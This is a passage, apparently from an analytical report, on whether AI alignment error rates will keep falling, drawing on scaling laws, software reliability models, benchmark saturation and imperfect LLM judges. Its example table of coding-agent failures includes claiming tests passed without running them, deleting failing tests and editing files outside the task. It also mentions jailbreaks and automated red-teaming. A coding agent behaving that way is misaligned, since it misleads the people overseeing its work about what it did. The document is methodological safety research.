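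Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend a comparable range for forecasts of loss, one that contains the predictions of every curve within a chosen tolerance of the best fit. The analyst picks this tolerance, which is 1% in their main example. It is not a level of statistical confidence, so the true value can still lie outside the range.

Another safeguard is to fit the curve to the older generations and check whether it predicts the newest ones. Lourie and colleagues did this with models of up to 34 million parameters, reserving one of 268 million for the final test, and well-tuned curves remained accurate over that range. But a held-out test provides little evidence about forecasts that reach further than the test itself. If an analyst fits curves A and B to the generations up to x = 8 and holds out x = 16, both curves predict 5.0% and both pass. The forecast that matters runs from x = 16 to x =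 400, a factor of 25, while all five generations span only a factor of 16.

Held-out data are also the fairest way to choose between formulas. A more flexible curve will always fit past scores at least as well as a simpler one that it includes as a special case, whether or not the extra flexibility reflects anything real. The LessWrong forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* considers whether a line with a bend fits a capability trend better than a straight line. A commenter pointed out that it always would, since the extra parameter could make it hit the last point exactly.

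METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long people need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human working time. The fitted difficulty curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Time horizons from this more flexible model predicted held-out results better than those from the usual model. The curve also implies that raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If alignment errors were plotted against time horizon, the trend could appear to change only because of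 this uneven scale.

The simplest check, which needs no curve fitting, is to calculate the local slope between neighbouring generations on a chart with two logarithmic axes. This slope is the logarithm of the ratio of their error rates divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their x values. Curve A has a slope of −0.50 at every doubling of effort, while curve B has slopes of −0.57, −0.53, −0.48 and −0.42. A slope that keeps shrinking towards zero is the first sign of a floor. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* recommends a related check of the gaps between the scores and the fitted curve. If the gaps change sign in a regular pattern instead of scattering at random, the slope or the floor has probably changed.

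Both checks need precise scores. With 500 items per generation, the standard error of the last slope is about 0.37, several times the difference between −0.42 and −0.50. Even with 20,000 items, it is about 0.06. According to the same report, a power law usually holds only in the middle of a learning curve, between an initial plateau where the model is little better than guessing and the final approach to the floor. Fitting one exponent to all three parts will give a misleading slope.

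### Few generations, many changes

In a scaling experiment, the researcher changes the size of a model or its training data and keeps everything else the same. But between one commercial model and the next, developers may change the training data, network design, training method, computing power and safety training together, so a curve through five generations has no single cause that an analyst could project forward.

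Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, illustrate what it takes to separate such causes. They took one published model design and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At the largest training budget they tested, newer data had made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs 3.7 times. A plot of performance against year would show only the combined gain. To do the same for alignment, a developer would have to train new models with old safety data and old models with new safety data. An outsider with only published scores cannot do this.

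Alignment error rates are also harder to predict than loss. Loss averages over very many word predictions and usually changes smoothly, whereas an error rate depends on whether each whole answer passes or fails. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. On others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, or got worse and then better. They add that performance on such tasks can depend on several stages of training, each with its own tuning problems. Safety training is one of those stages, so a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that a model's rate of lying or of harmful answers will also change smoothly.

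Researchers have fitted laws to safety measures, but these laws do not always describe change from one generation of models to the next. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues, for instance, extrapolate over the number of queries to one model, so they do not predict the error rate of the next generation.

### When the trend itself changes

Some learning curves consist of stretches with different slopes. Researchers describe these with "broken neural scaling laws", formulas in which one power law bends into another. With a single bend, the error rate is

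e(x) = E + A·x^(−b)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

Well before x = d, the excess over the floor falls with exponent b. Well after it, the exponent is b + c, so the decline is steeper if c is positive and shallower if c is negative. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. This formula can describe many shapes that a simple power law cannot, but each bend adds three constants to the original three. Five generations are too few to determine six constants, and even a large amount of data cannot reveal a bend that lies well beyond it.

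A recent example is the loss of OpenAI's models during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is measured as log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next word or word fragment (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. Those values correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 45% for the correct next word or fragment.

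In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted loss figures for 13 OpenAI models by date and fitted two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A standard scaling law would suggest that the yearly fall should shrink if a developer multiplies its computing power by the same factor every year, because each increase removes the same share of a shrinking gap between the loss and its minimum. At the fitted rates, loss fell by about 0.12 over nine months on the new line, compared with less than 0.02 had the old line continued.

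METR puts the factor at about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026, in Swedish). The evidence that there was a break is stronger than the evidence for its size, but people disagree about what caused it, and their explanations lead to different forecasts.

One explanation is that OpenAI caught up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, as the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, the company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The steep section would then reflect a backlog of improvements arriving together with a larger computing budget, and it would end when the backlog ran out. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but considers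 it the default explanation.

The data before the break are at least consistent with this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2's loss was little different from that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older. An analyst who had fitted a floor to those two models alone could easily have put it only slightly below GPT-4's 0.91. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but they did so through training after pretraining, which this measure does not include.

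Other doubts concern the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a worry that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI splits text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but concedes that there are few test data. Raschka would like to see the same points plotted against training computation, which could settle part of the argument. If OpenAI suddenly used much more computing power in 2026, a sharp bend in the plot over time might become an ordinary power law in the plot against computation.

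Data from elsewhere give only partial support for a general acceleration. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Two broad indices of what models can do showed no break at that point. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers to reason, which would affect the indices but not the loss. Because the loss and the indices had different trends for the same models, whether an analyst finds a break in alignment errors could depend on which one they use to measure progress.

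Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* had a similar result with four measures of capability. Progress on three of them sped up around the time that developers began training models to reason at length, but progress on the fourth did not, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that the new training had not focused on this fourth test, which gives models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. Improvement in one kind of score therefore doesn't guarantee improvement in another, even among tests of the same general ability.

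Combining developers' results in one curve can also create or hide a break. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread that dates from 2024, looks at the best capability score of any developer over time. The slope of that curve roughly doubled in 2024. Separate curves for each company show that OpenAI's progress sped up then, while Anthropic's sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Each company accelerated once and led the field afterwards, so the two changes did not mean that the whole industry had accelerated twice. A curve of the lowest alignment error rate at any company could likewise bend because a different company had taken the lead.

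OpenAI's loss curve bent toward faster improvement, but an alignment error rate could bend either way. It might start falling again when a developer finds a better training method, or stop falling when models acquire abilities that the existing method wasn't designed for. If an error rate has been flat for three model generations, its developer should first check whether safety effort rose over that period. If it didn't, the rate may have stayed flat only because the developer put in too little effort.

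## Do the remaining failures run out, or do new ones keep appearing?

A curve fitted to error rates uses only the totals, but the individual failures give more information, because the curve's shape depends on how many kinds of failure remain, how often each occurs and whether new ones keep appearing. Software engineers have studied these questions since the 1970s under the name "reliability growth", which means the fall in a system's failure rate as people find and fix its faults. A fault is a defect in the program that causes a failure when an input triggers it.

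### Finite and unlimited failures

Testers run a program on inputs that resemble real use, note when it fails, fix the fault and keep testing. A reliability growth model turns this record into a formula for the failure rate λ after t hours of testing. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Ullah, Morisio and Vetro', 2013) lists eight common models, two of which make opposite assumptions about whether failures eventually run out.

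In the Goel-Okumoto model, from 1979, a program starts with N faults, and each causes failures at the same rate b until somebody fixes it. After t hours, about N·e^(−bt) faults are left, so the failure rate is

λ(t) = N·b·e^(−bt)

The Musa-Okumoto model, from 1984, sets no limit on the number of failures. Each fix lowers the failure rate by roughly the same proportion, θ, instead of by the same amount. Since fixes happen at the rate λ, this means dλ/dt = −θλ², and the solution is

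λ(t) = λ0 / (λ0θt + 1)

where λ0 is the failure rate at the start. Both rates tend to zero, so even an unlimited supply of failures does not imply a floor. The difference is in the speed. Suppose that both programs start with ten failures an hour and reach one an hour after 23 hours of testing.

| Failures per hour | Testing time, Goel-Okumoto | Testing time, Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 hours | 23 hours |
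| 0.1 | 46 hours | 253 hours |
| 0.01 | 69 hours | 2,560 hours |

The Goel-Okumoto program began with 100 faults, and testers have probably found them all after 69 hours. In the Musa-Okumoto program, testers must find another 59 failures for each tenfold drop in the failure rate, and each drop takes about ten times as much testing as the one before.

Malaiya's (2020) lecture notes, *Software Reliability Growth*, call the usual label for this second type, "infinite-faults model", misleading. The formula works as long as testers have found fewer failures than the program has faults, which is practically always true. In the example, lowering the rate from ten failures an hour to one in a billion hours would reveal only about 590 failures but take 2.9 million years.

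### Where a floor comes from

A failure rate can settle above zero only if something keeps supplying new faults. Suppose that g new faults arrive each week from outside, that people fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that each fix introduces q new faults on average. In the long run, failures reveal faults as fast as new ones arrive, so

λ = g + qλ, which gives λ = g / (1 − q)

If one new fault a week arrives from outside and every five fixes introduce another, the rate settles at 1.25 failures a week. If none arrive from outside, bad fixes slow the decline but do not stop it, as long as each fix introduces fewer than one new fault on average. For an AI model, outside sources of new faults include attackers who invent new methods, abilities that let the model misbehave in new ways, and users who find new uses for it.

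More testing does not reduce this total, but it changes who encounters the failures. If testers put a system through nine times as much realistic use as the public does, they will find about nine in ten of the new faults before the public does. A developer can therefore lower a floor of this kind by testing faster.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, most growth models assume that every fix works or average out the setbacks. They note that a fix with no effect is easy to model, but one that creates a new fault is much harder, and few researchers had tried. They considered this a serious gap for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do.

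### Why debugging slows down

Littlewood and Strigini give an example from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units, nearly twelvefold. The estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. If that mean time grows as a power of the test time, the exponent is

ln(1,054 / 289) / ln(74,364 / 6,380) ≈ 0.53

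Another tenfold gain would then require about 80 times as much testing as the project had already done (10^(1/0.53)). Other formulas fitted to the same two end points give very different answers.

| Formula | Mean time to failure it gives at the 90th failure (recorded estimate: 617) | Total testing for another tenfold gain, as a multiple of testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | 447 | 2.6 |
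| Musa-Okumoto | 548 | 12 |
| Power law | 646 | 79 |

The power law is closest to the recorded mean times in the middle of the record, although those times are themselves estimates from a growth model. Its exponent was about 0.50 before the 90th failure and 0.58 after it, so returns diminished but there was no sign of a floor.

Returns diminish because some faults cause failures more often than others. A fault that causes failures at rate r survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−rt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is r·e^(−rt). This is largest when r = 1/t. After 1,000 hours, the faults that matter most are those that appear about once in 1,000 hours. Testers have probably already removed the more frequent faults, and the rarer ones add little to the failure rate. As testing continues, the remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one lowers the failure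 rate by less.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 of these faults prevents one failure every 50 years. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many failures. A developer's count of fixed jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the developer also reports how often people would have run into them.

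Rare faults surface when enough copies of a program are running. With 5,000 copies in constant use, a fault that occurs once in 5,000 years of use will appear about once a year. Rare failures will surface even faster in an AI model with hundreds of millions of users, provided that somebody recognises and reports them.

### What real failure records show

Data from real projects have not settled whether the stock of faults is better treated as finite or unlimited. *Are Infinite-Failure NHPP-Based Software Reliability Models Useful?* (2022) compared finite and unlimited versions of 11 formulas on records from 16 projects. The best finite version fitted the observed failure counts more closely in every project. In the eight projects with weekly or similar counts, the best unlimited version gave better forecasts in seven when fitted to the first 20% of the record, but in only one when fitted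 to 80%. In nearly all the projects, the finite versions also gave higher estimates of the chance that the software would run without failure, although testers went on to find more faults.

Ullah and colleagues found a similar gap between fit and prediction in 50 datasets of failures. The Musa-Okumoto formula fitted all 50 well. When the researchers fitted it to the first two thirds of each dataset and forecast the rest, it both fitted well and forecast accurately in 20 of the 32 industrial datasets but only 4 of the 18 open-source ones.

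Choosing a formula separately for each project may not help either. In an experiment reprinted in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, a NASA-funded report by Miller (1991), Keiller and Miller predicted the remaining failures of 20 programs from different points in their testing. Forecasts from the logarithmic (Musa-Okumoto) formula missed by 65% of the true number on average, and those from the exponential (Goel-Okumoto) formula by 71%. The exponential formula tended to predict too few failures, and this measure caps such errors at 100% while leaving overestimates uncapped. Keiller and Miller also tried eight rules that picked a formula for each program based on the formula's fit or past predictions. All eight did worse than using the logarithmic formula every time.

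In another paper in Miller's report, Sofer and Miller avoid choosing a formula. If an analyst assumes only that the failure rate is falling and that the fall is slowing, the possible futures range from a rate that stays where it is to one that drops in a straight line to zero. The range narrows if the analyst also makes assumptions about how the decline slows. An AI developer with a few years of failure records is in much the same position. If a formula that assumes a finite number of failures fits those records well, that is weak evidence that the failures will run out. If the formula's forecasts are wrong, they will probably be too optimistic.

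### Estimating what nobody has seen

Even without a growth model, testers can estimate how likely they are to meet a new type of failure. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is based on the number of types that have appeared exactly once. Suppose testers have collected 50 failures of a coding agent, an AI model that uses tools to write and edit software.

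| Type of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Reports that tests passed without running them | 20 |
| Edits files outside its task | 12 |
| Ignores an explicit instruction | 8 |
| Deletes a failing test | 4 |
| Exposes a password | 2 |
| Four other types | 1 each |

Four of the 50 failures are each the only one of their type, so the chance that the next failure will be of an unseen type is about 4/50, or 8%. This is because any of the 50 could have come last, and if one of those four had, the testers would not have seen its type among the other 49. If the 50 failures came from 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session will show a new type of failure is about 4/1,000, or 0.4%.

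The estimate is rough in small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds however common or rare each type is. At 95% confidence, the bound is 16 percentage points with 1,000 observations, and reducing it to one point takes about 260,000. Typical errors are smaller because the bound covers the worst case.

Developers can estimate the chance that an AI system's next session will show a new type of failure. If they check this estimate repeatedly and stop testing when it looks low, it may be low only by luck. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) correct for this with an upper bound that has a 95% chance of holding throughout the test, so testers can stop at any time. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538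 categories with the help of a language model. In simulated test runs on these sessions, the chance of a new type of failure in the next session fell slowly, from about 15% to below 10%. Certifying that it was below 10% took about 3,000 sessions on average.

That decline is slow partly because there are so many categories. A failure rate of 15% means roughly 750 failures in the whole collection, or fewer than two per category, so new types were bound to keep turning up. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same effect in recordings from wearable motion sensors. When they divided the same recordings into 14, 44 and then 78 types of situation, the estimated share of use in rarely seen situations rose. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as a new type if the fixes already in place would not have prevented it.

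They also proved that the chance of an unseen failure tends to zero if the pattern of use stays the same and the possible outputs can be listed one by one, even if the list is infinite. However, the proof doesn't show how quickly the chance falls. In one of their artificial examples, every failure is of a new type, and the chance stays at 5% however long the test runs. The estimate also doesn't account for severity, so the unseen 1% could include the most harmful failure.

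Broader categories give a more hopeful picture. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, cite an atlas that sorts the errors of 83 language models into only 17 types. They argue that new types can keep appearing without end across all possible uses, but they assume that the number is limited within a fixed deployment, such as reviewing one country's contracts with the same tools and standards. They also assume that the number of known types grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. At that maximum rate, their cautious planning figure implies that finding five more types takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more about 220 times as many.

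These figures come from the final counts in published error collections, not from records of how the counts grew. Arbuzov and colleagues say the missing test is a discovery curve, which plots the number of known failure types against the number of failures observed within one deployment. The simulations by Li and colleagues come close to this test, but they sample from past sessions and nobody fixes anything along the way.

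### How far the comparison with software goes

As in ordinary software, some failures in AI models are far more common than others. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of a harmful answer to individual queries and found that it was far higher for some than for others. Testing will therefore tend to reveal the common failures first, and progress per hour of testing will slow even if nothing is wrong with the method.

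A programmer who fixes a fault usually changes a few lines and leaves the rest alone, but retraining an AI model can change its behaviour everywhere at once. It can remove thousands of failures, bring back old ones and create others. Because a fix may not remove exactly one failure, a growth model can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. A growth model should suit the filters around an AI model better, since a developer can update a filter without retraining the AI model.

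Each request to an AI model has its own chance of a harmful answer, so the model's failures are not separate bugs that are either present or absent. Angell and colleagues found that this chance can change greatly with the wording. Training may make a failure rarer for one wording but leave it common for another, which makes it unclear whether to count the failure as fixed.

Growth models also require tests that resemble normal use, whereas red-teaming, the deliberate search for weaknesses, concentrates on the inputs most likely to cause failures. Zhao compares tests of normal use to a driving test, and red-teaming to the lessons before it, in which an instructor repeats the hardest manoeuvres. *CART* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that uses each result to choose the next attack, and warns that the system's discoveries do not estimate failure rates in deployment. Attackers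 search in the same way, so a skilled one may find in a day a weakness that ordinary users would meet once in 5,000 years. For deliberate misuse, the time needed to discover a new jailbreak is therefore a more useful measure than the failure rate in normal use.

A developer could still estimate g and q, which determine the floor, from its own records. After each retraining, it would rerun all known failures and a large set of tests that the old model passed. q is the number of failure types the retraining caused divided by the number it fixed, and g is the number of new types that arrive each month from new attacks, tools or uses. If a retraining fixes 40 types and causes 10, q is 0.25. If g is six, the developer should expect about eight new types a month in the long run (6 / (1 − 0.25)). Faster testing would catch more of them before users do, but to reduce their number, the developer would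 have to cause fewer new failures with each retraining or limit what attackers and users can reach.

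## Has progress stopped, or can the benchmark no longer show it?

A developer may still be finding and fixing failures long after its benchmark scores have stopped changing. Error rates level off on a chart when models stop improving, but they look the same when nearly every model passes nearly every item, when some items are marked with the wrong answer, or when the judge makes mistakes.

### Saturation and stagnation

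*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models score near the ceiling and are too close to tell apart statistically. A benchmark has stagnated when its top models are just as close but score well below the ceiling. Stagnation can end when developers find a better method, and the EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the study, gives the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI V1 as an example.

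Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. It starts from the standard error of each score on a test with n items:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / √n )

The textbook formula divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results, and a 500-item test therefore counts as if it had only 22 items. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is

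SE(gap) = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap), and the index is exp(−R²). The index equals 1 when the two scores are the same and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. The standard error of the gap is 3.4 percentage points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. With the textbook formula, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index only 0.14, which counts as low. The one-point gap is not statistically significant by conventional standards with either formula, so the top models are hard to tell apart, but the benchmark's category depends heavily on which formula is used. Across all the benchmarks in the study, switching to the textbook formula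 keeps the ranking much the same (a correlation of 0.92) but moves 82% of them to a different one of the five categories.

The index also cannot show whether a task is solved, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated mix of tasks, has an index of 0.99 although its top models scored only about 79%. This is stagnation by the definition above, but it can be seen only from the scores. For safety, even a score of 99% can leave the error rate far above the required level.

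Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index's formula includes the number of items. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

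Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Open-ended questions saturated about as often as multiple-choice ones, and varied wording did not help reliably. Keeping the test items secret did not help either, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be sure. Multilingual benchmarks seemed more durable, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which may explain the difference.

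The study covers little of alignment, with only one general safety benchmark, AIR-Bench 2024, and a few tests of truthfulness or factual accuracy, such as TruthfulQA, whose index is a moderate 0.55. Research that focuses on safety benchmarks has produced widely varying results. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that 67 of 77 models gave safe answers to more than 95% of the prompts in Anthropic Red Team, a set of hostile dialogues written by people, but none of 82 models did so on AIR-Bench 2024. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined four sets of harmful requests in the public test suite HELM Safety. The average model passed 92% to 94% of the items on three of them. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average was 67%, under a strict rule that counted an answer as safe only if both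 judges gave it full marks.

### Wrong test items

Suppose that 3% of the prompts in a set of harmful requests are actually harmless. A model that behaves perfectly will answer them, and its measured error rate will be 3%. A model can get below 3% only by refusing requests that it should answer, so below that level a lower error rate means worse behaviour. Tests of programming ability have had a similar problem. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, many of the tasks that models kept failing had checks that rejected working solutions.

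In image recognition, researchers have measured both the faulty benchmark items and the real remaining errors. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as horses and ships. Image classifiers recognise almost all of them, but an attacker can fool a classifier by changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier to label attacked pictures correctly. By early 2024, after a decade of work, the best classifier still labelled only 71% of the pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

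In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether larger models and more data would close the gap. They trained classifiers with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted a power law whose floor could vary with picture quality. Their best classifier reached 74%, a record at the time, but the fitted curve flattened near 90% even for unlimited training pictures of perfect quality.

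A floor fitted so far from the data would be weak evidence on its own, but Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best classifier. From this small study, they estimated that people would score about 90% too. In roughly a tenth of the pictures, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label was no longer right. For example, people disagreed that a picture labelled "horse" showed a horse. A classifier that labelled every picture as people do would therefore be marked wrong about 10% of the time.

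Even if the classifier failed on every invalid picture, about 16 percentage points of its 26% error rate would still be real mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that removing these by scaling alone would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Their record-setting classifier had used a little over 10^21, roughly a billionth as many.

So the test was faulty, and the method was also too slow. Somebody who discovered only the bad labels might have decided that the problem was nearly solved. Without knowing about the labels, a person looking at how much scaling was needed might have kept aiming for 100%, a score no classifier could properly reach. Replacing the bad pictures would have raised the highest achievable score without making the classifiers any better.

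More recent comparisons do not suggest that the problem has gone away, but they do not track the best results. *VanillaBench* (2026) covers a selection of CIFAR-10 classifiers that correctly classified 27% to 64% of attacked pictures, so even the best of them was weaker than the 2024 record. It reports much slower progress on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes.

Alignment researchers can run the same check with little effort by rereading the items that the best models still fail and estimating how much of the remaining error comes from faults in the test. They should also reread some of the items that models pass, because a faulty item can also cause a bad response to be scored as a pass.

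### Imperfect judges

On many alignment tests, a language model decides whether each answer is acceptable. Suppose that this judge catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If the true error rate is p, the test reports

r = 0.90·p + 0.01·(1 − p)

When the true rate falls tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, the reported rate falls by only about 7%, from 1.09% to 1.01%. It can never drop below 1%, because the judge wrongly flags 1% of good items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about rare rule violations on online platforms. The relative error from false alarms grows as f/p, where f is the share of good items wrongly flagged and p is the true rate. In this example, f/p rises from 10 to 100.

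If people have measured how often the judge is wrong, a tester can correct for it. Let t be the share of bad answers that the judge catches. The reported rate is then

r = t·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (t − f)·p

and solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (t − f)

In the example, (1.09% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) gives the true rate of 0.1%. This is the Rogan-Gladen formula from 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate t and f from a sample of answers that people have also labelled, and add a confidence interval that allows for errors in those estimates.

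When failures are rare, a small error in f can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If f is really 1% but the tester believes it is 0.9%, the corrected rate is 0.21%, twice the true value. If the tester believes it is 1.1%, the corrected rate is negative. To get within 0.05 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 190,000 good answers just to measure f. With that much labelling, they could have counted the failures directly and measured the rate more precisely.

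It would take less work for people to check only the answers that the judge flags. Out of 100,000 answers, the judge would flag about 1,090 at the higher error rate, of which 90 would be real failures. At the lower rate, it would flag about 1,010, including 9 real failures. By reading about 2,100 answers in all, people would see the tenfold improvement that is hidden in the raw rates.

This removes the false alarms but not the failures that the judge misses, and there can be many of those. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the judge recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one case it flagged nothing. The study concludes that a judged error rate of zero sets no upper limit on the true rate unless people have independently labelled some of the answers.

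The correction also becomes unstable when t and f are close together, that is, when the judge can barely distinguish bad answers from good ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against using a judge's errors on one model to correct another model's scores. On a set of biology questions, the same judge had a t − f of 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. Using a single correction for both models' biology scores could reverse their ranking, with a confidence interval that made the result look certain. An alignment trend carries the same risk if newer models fail in subtler ways than the model on which the developer tested the judge.

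Judges in actual safety tests make errors of both kinds. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a combination of three automated evaluators with human labels on 600 answers to jailbreak attempts. The evaluators wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, including a third of those in biology. At that rate of false flags, a model that no attack could break would still seem to fail 2.3% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,442 answers labelled by people, found that in tests with adversarial attacks, judges were on average only slightly better than chance and substantially overstated how often the attacks worked.

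### Comparing models after a benchmark fills up

A short test eventually stops detecting improvement, even if its items and judge are perfect. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts, so the lowest nonzero error rate it can show is 1%. If a model makes no errors on it, the rule of three implies only that the model's error rate is probably below 3%. Kaur argues that such benchmarks are still worth running, as long as developers state the smallest harm rate each one can detect.

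More items or harder ones would help, but then the new scores are no longer comparable with the old. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, offers a partial solution. It estimates the probability that a model passes an item as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes it half the time. A computer estimates all of these values together from a table of which models passed which items. Because the estimate of θ allows for the difficulty of the items, models that answered different items can share one scale. A tester could therefore replace exhausted items with harder ones and continue the old trend line, provided that enough models had answered both sets.

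The formula also shows which items are worth keeping. An item's information about a model's ability is a²·P(1 − P), which is largest when the model passes the item half the time. An item the model passes 99% of the time gives about 1/25 as much information.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with senior authors at the UK AI Security Institute, applied the method to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and to 192 models. They first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. Then, for the 134 models with complete scores, they looked for a smaller number of underlying traits that could account for the differences. Three traits explained 77% of the variance, compared with 47% for a single one:

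- refusal strictness, which raises scores on harmful requests and lowers them on harmless requests that look harmful
- truthfulness, which was almost unrelated to strictness
- contextual harm, which two benchmarks measured, one of them about health

The evidence is strong for at least two traits but weaker for the third, and the traits' names only describe which benchmarks go together. Still, the result gives another reason why an overall safety score might level off. If a developer makes a model stricter, its losses on harmless requests can cancel out its gains on harmful ones, so the average stays the same while both error rates change. Even one benchmark can mix several traits. Stewart and colleagues found that three traits predicted models' results on HarmBench better than one did, with separate traits for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted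 text.

Item response theory can also spread out models that crowd together near the top. Among the 67 models above 95% on Anthropic Red Team, Spagliardi and colleagues estimated abilities from 1.19 to 6.06, a very wide range on a scale where 1 is a typical difference between models. Part of this gain doesn't require the theory. A logarithmic chart of error rates would show just as clearly the difference between a model that fails on 43 of the 1,000 prompts (a score of 95.7%) and one that fails on a single prompt (99.9%).

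The method also cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99% on several individual benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate a model's score on each from about ten items, choosing each item according to the model's previous answers. Developers could use such short tests to track a model throughout its training. But a short test can at best reproduce the full benchmark's result, and it doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in actual use.

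The method also cannot recover information that the answers don't contain, so two models that pass every item get the same ability estimate even if their true error rates differ. The estimates depend on the judge too. On HarmBench alone, a formula that gives even the weakest model some chance of passing fitted slightly better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues think this may be because the judge was lenient on some items.

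When every model passes a benchmark, the transcripts may still be informative. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this with benchmarks of ability in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. A language model compared transcripts from pairs of models on problems that both had solved, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how well newer models would do on harder problems. The squared error of these predictions was 5.3 times smaller than that of predictions from saturated scores alone. The comparison favours the transcript method, because the score-based predictions gave every new model the average ability of the older ones.

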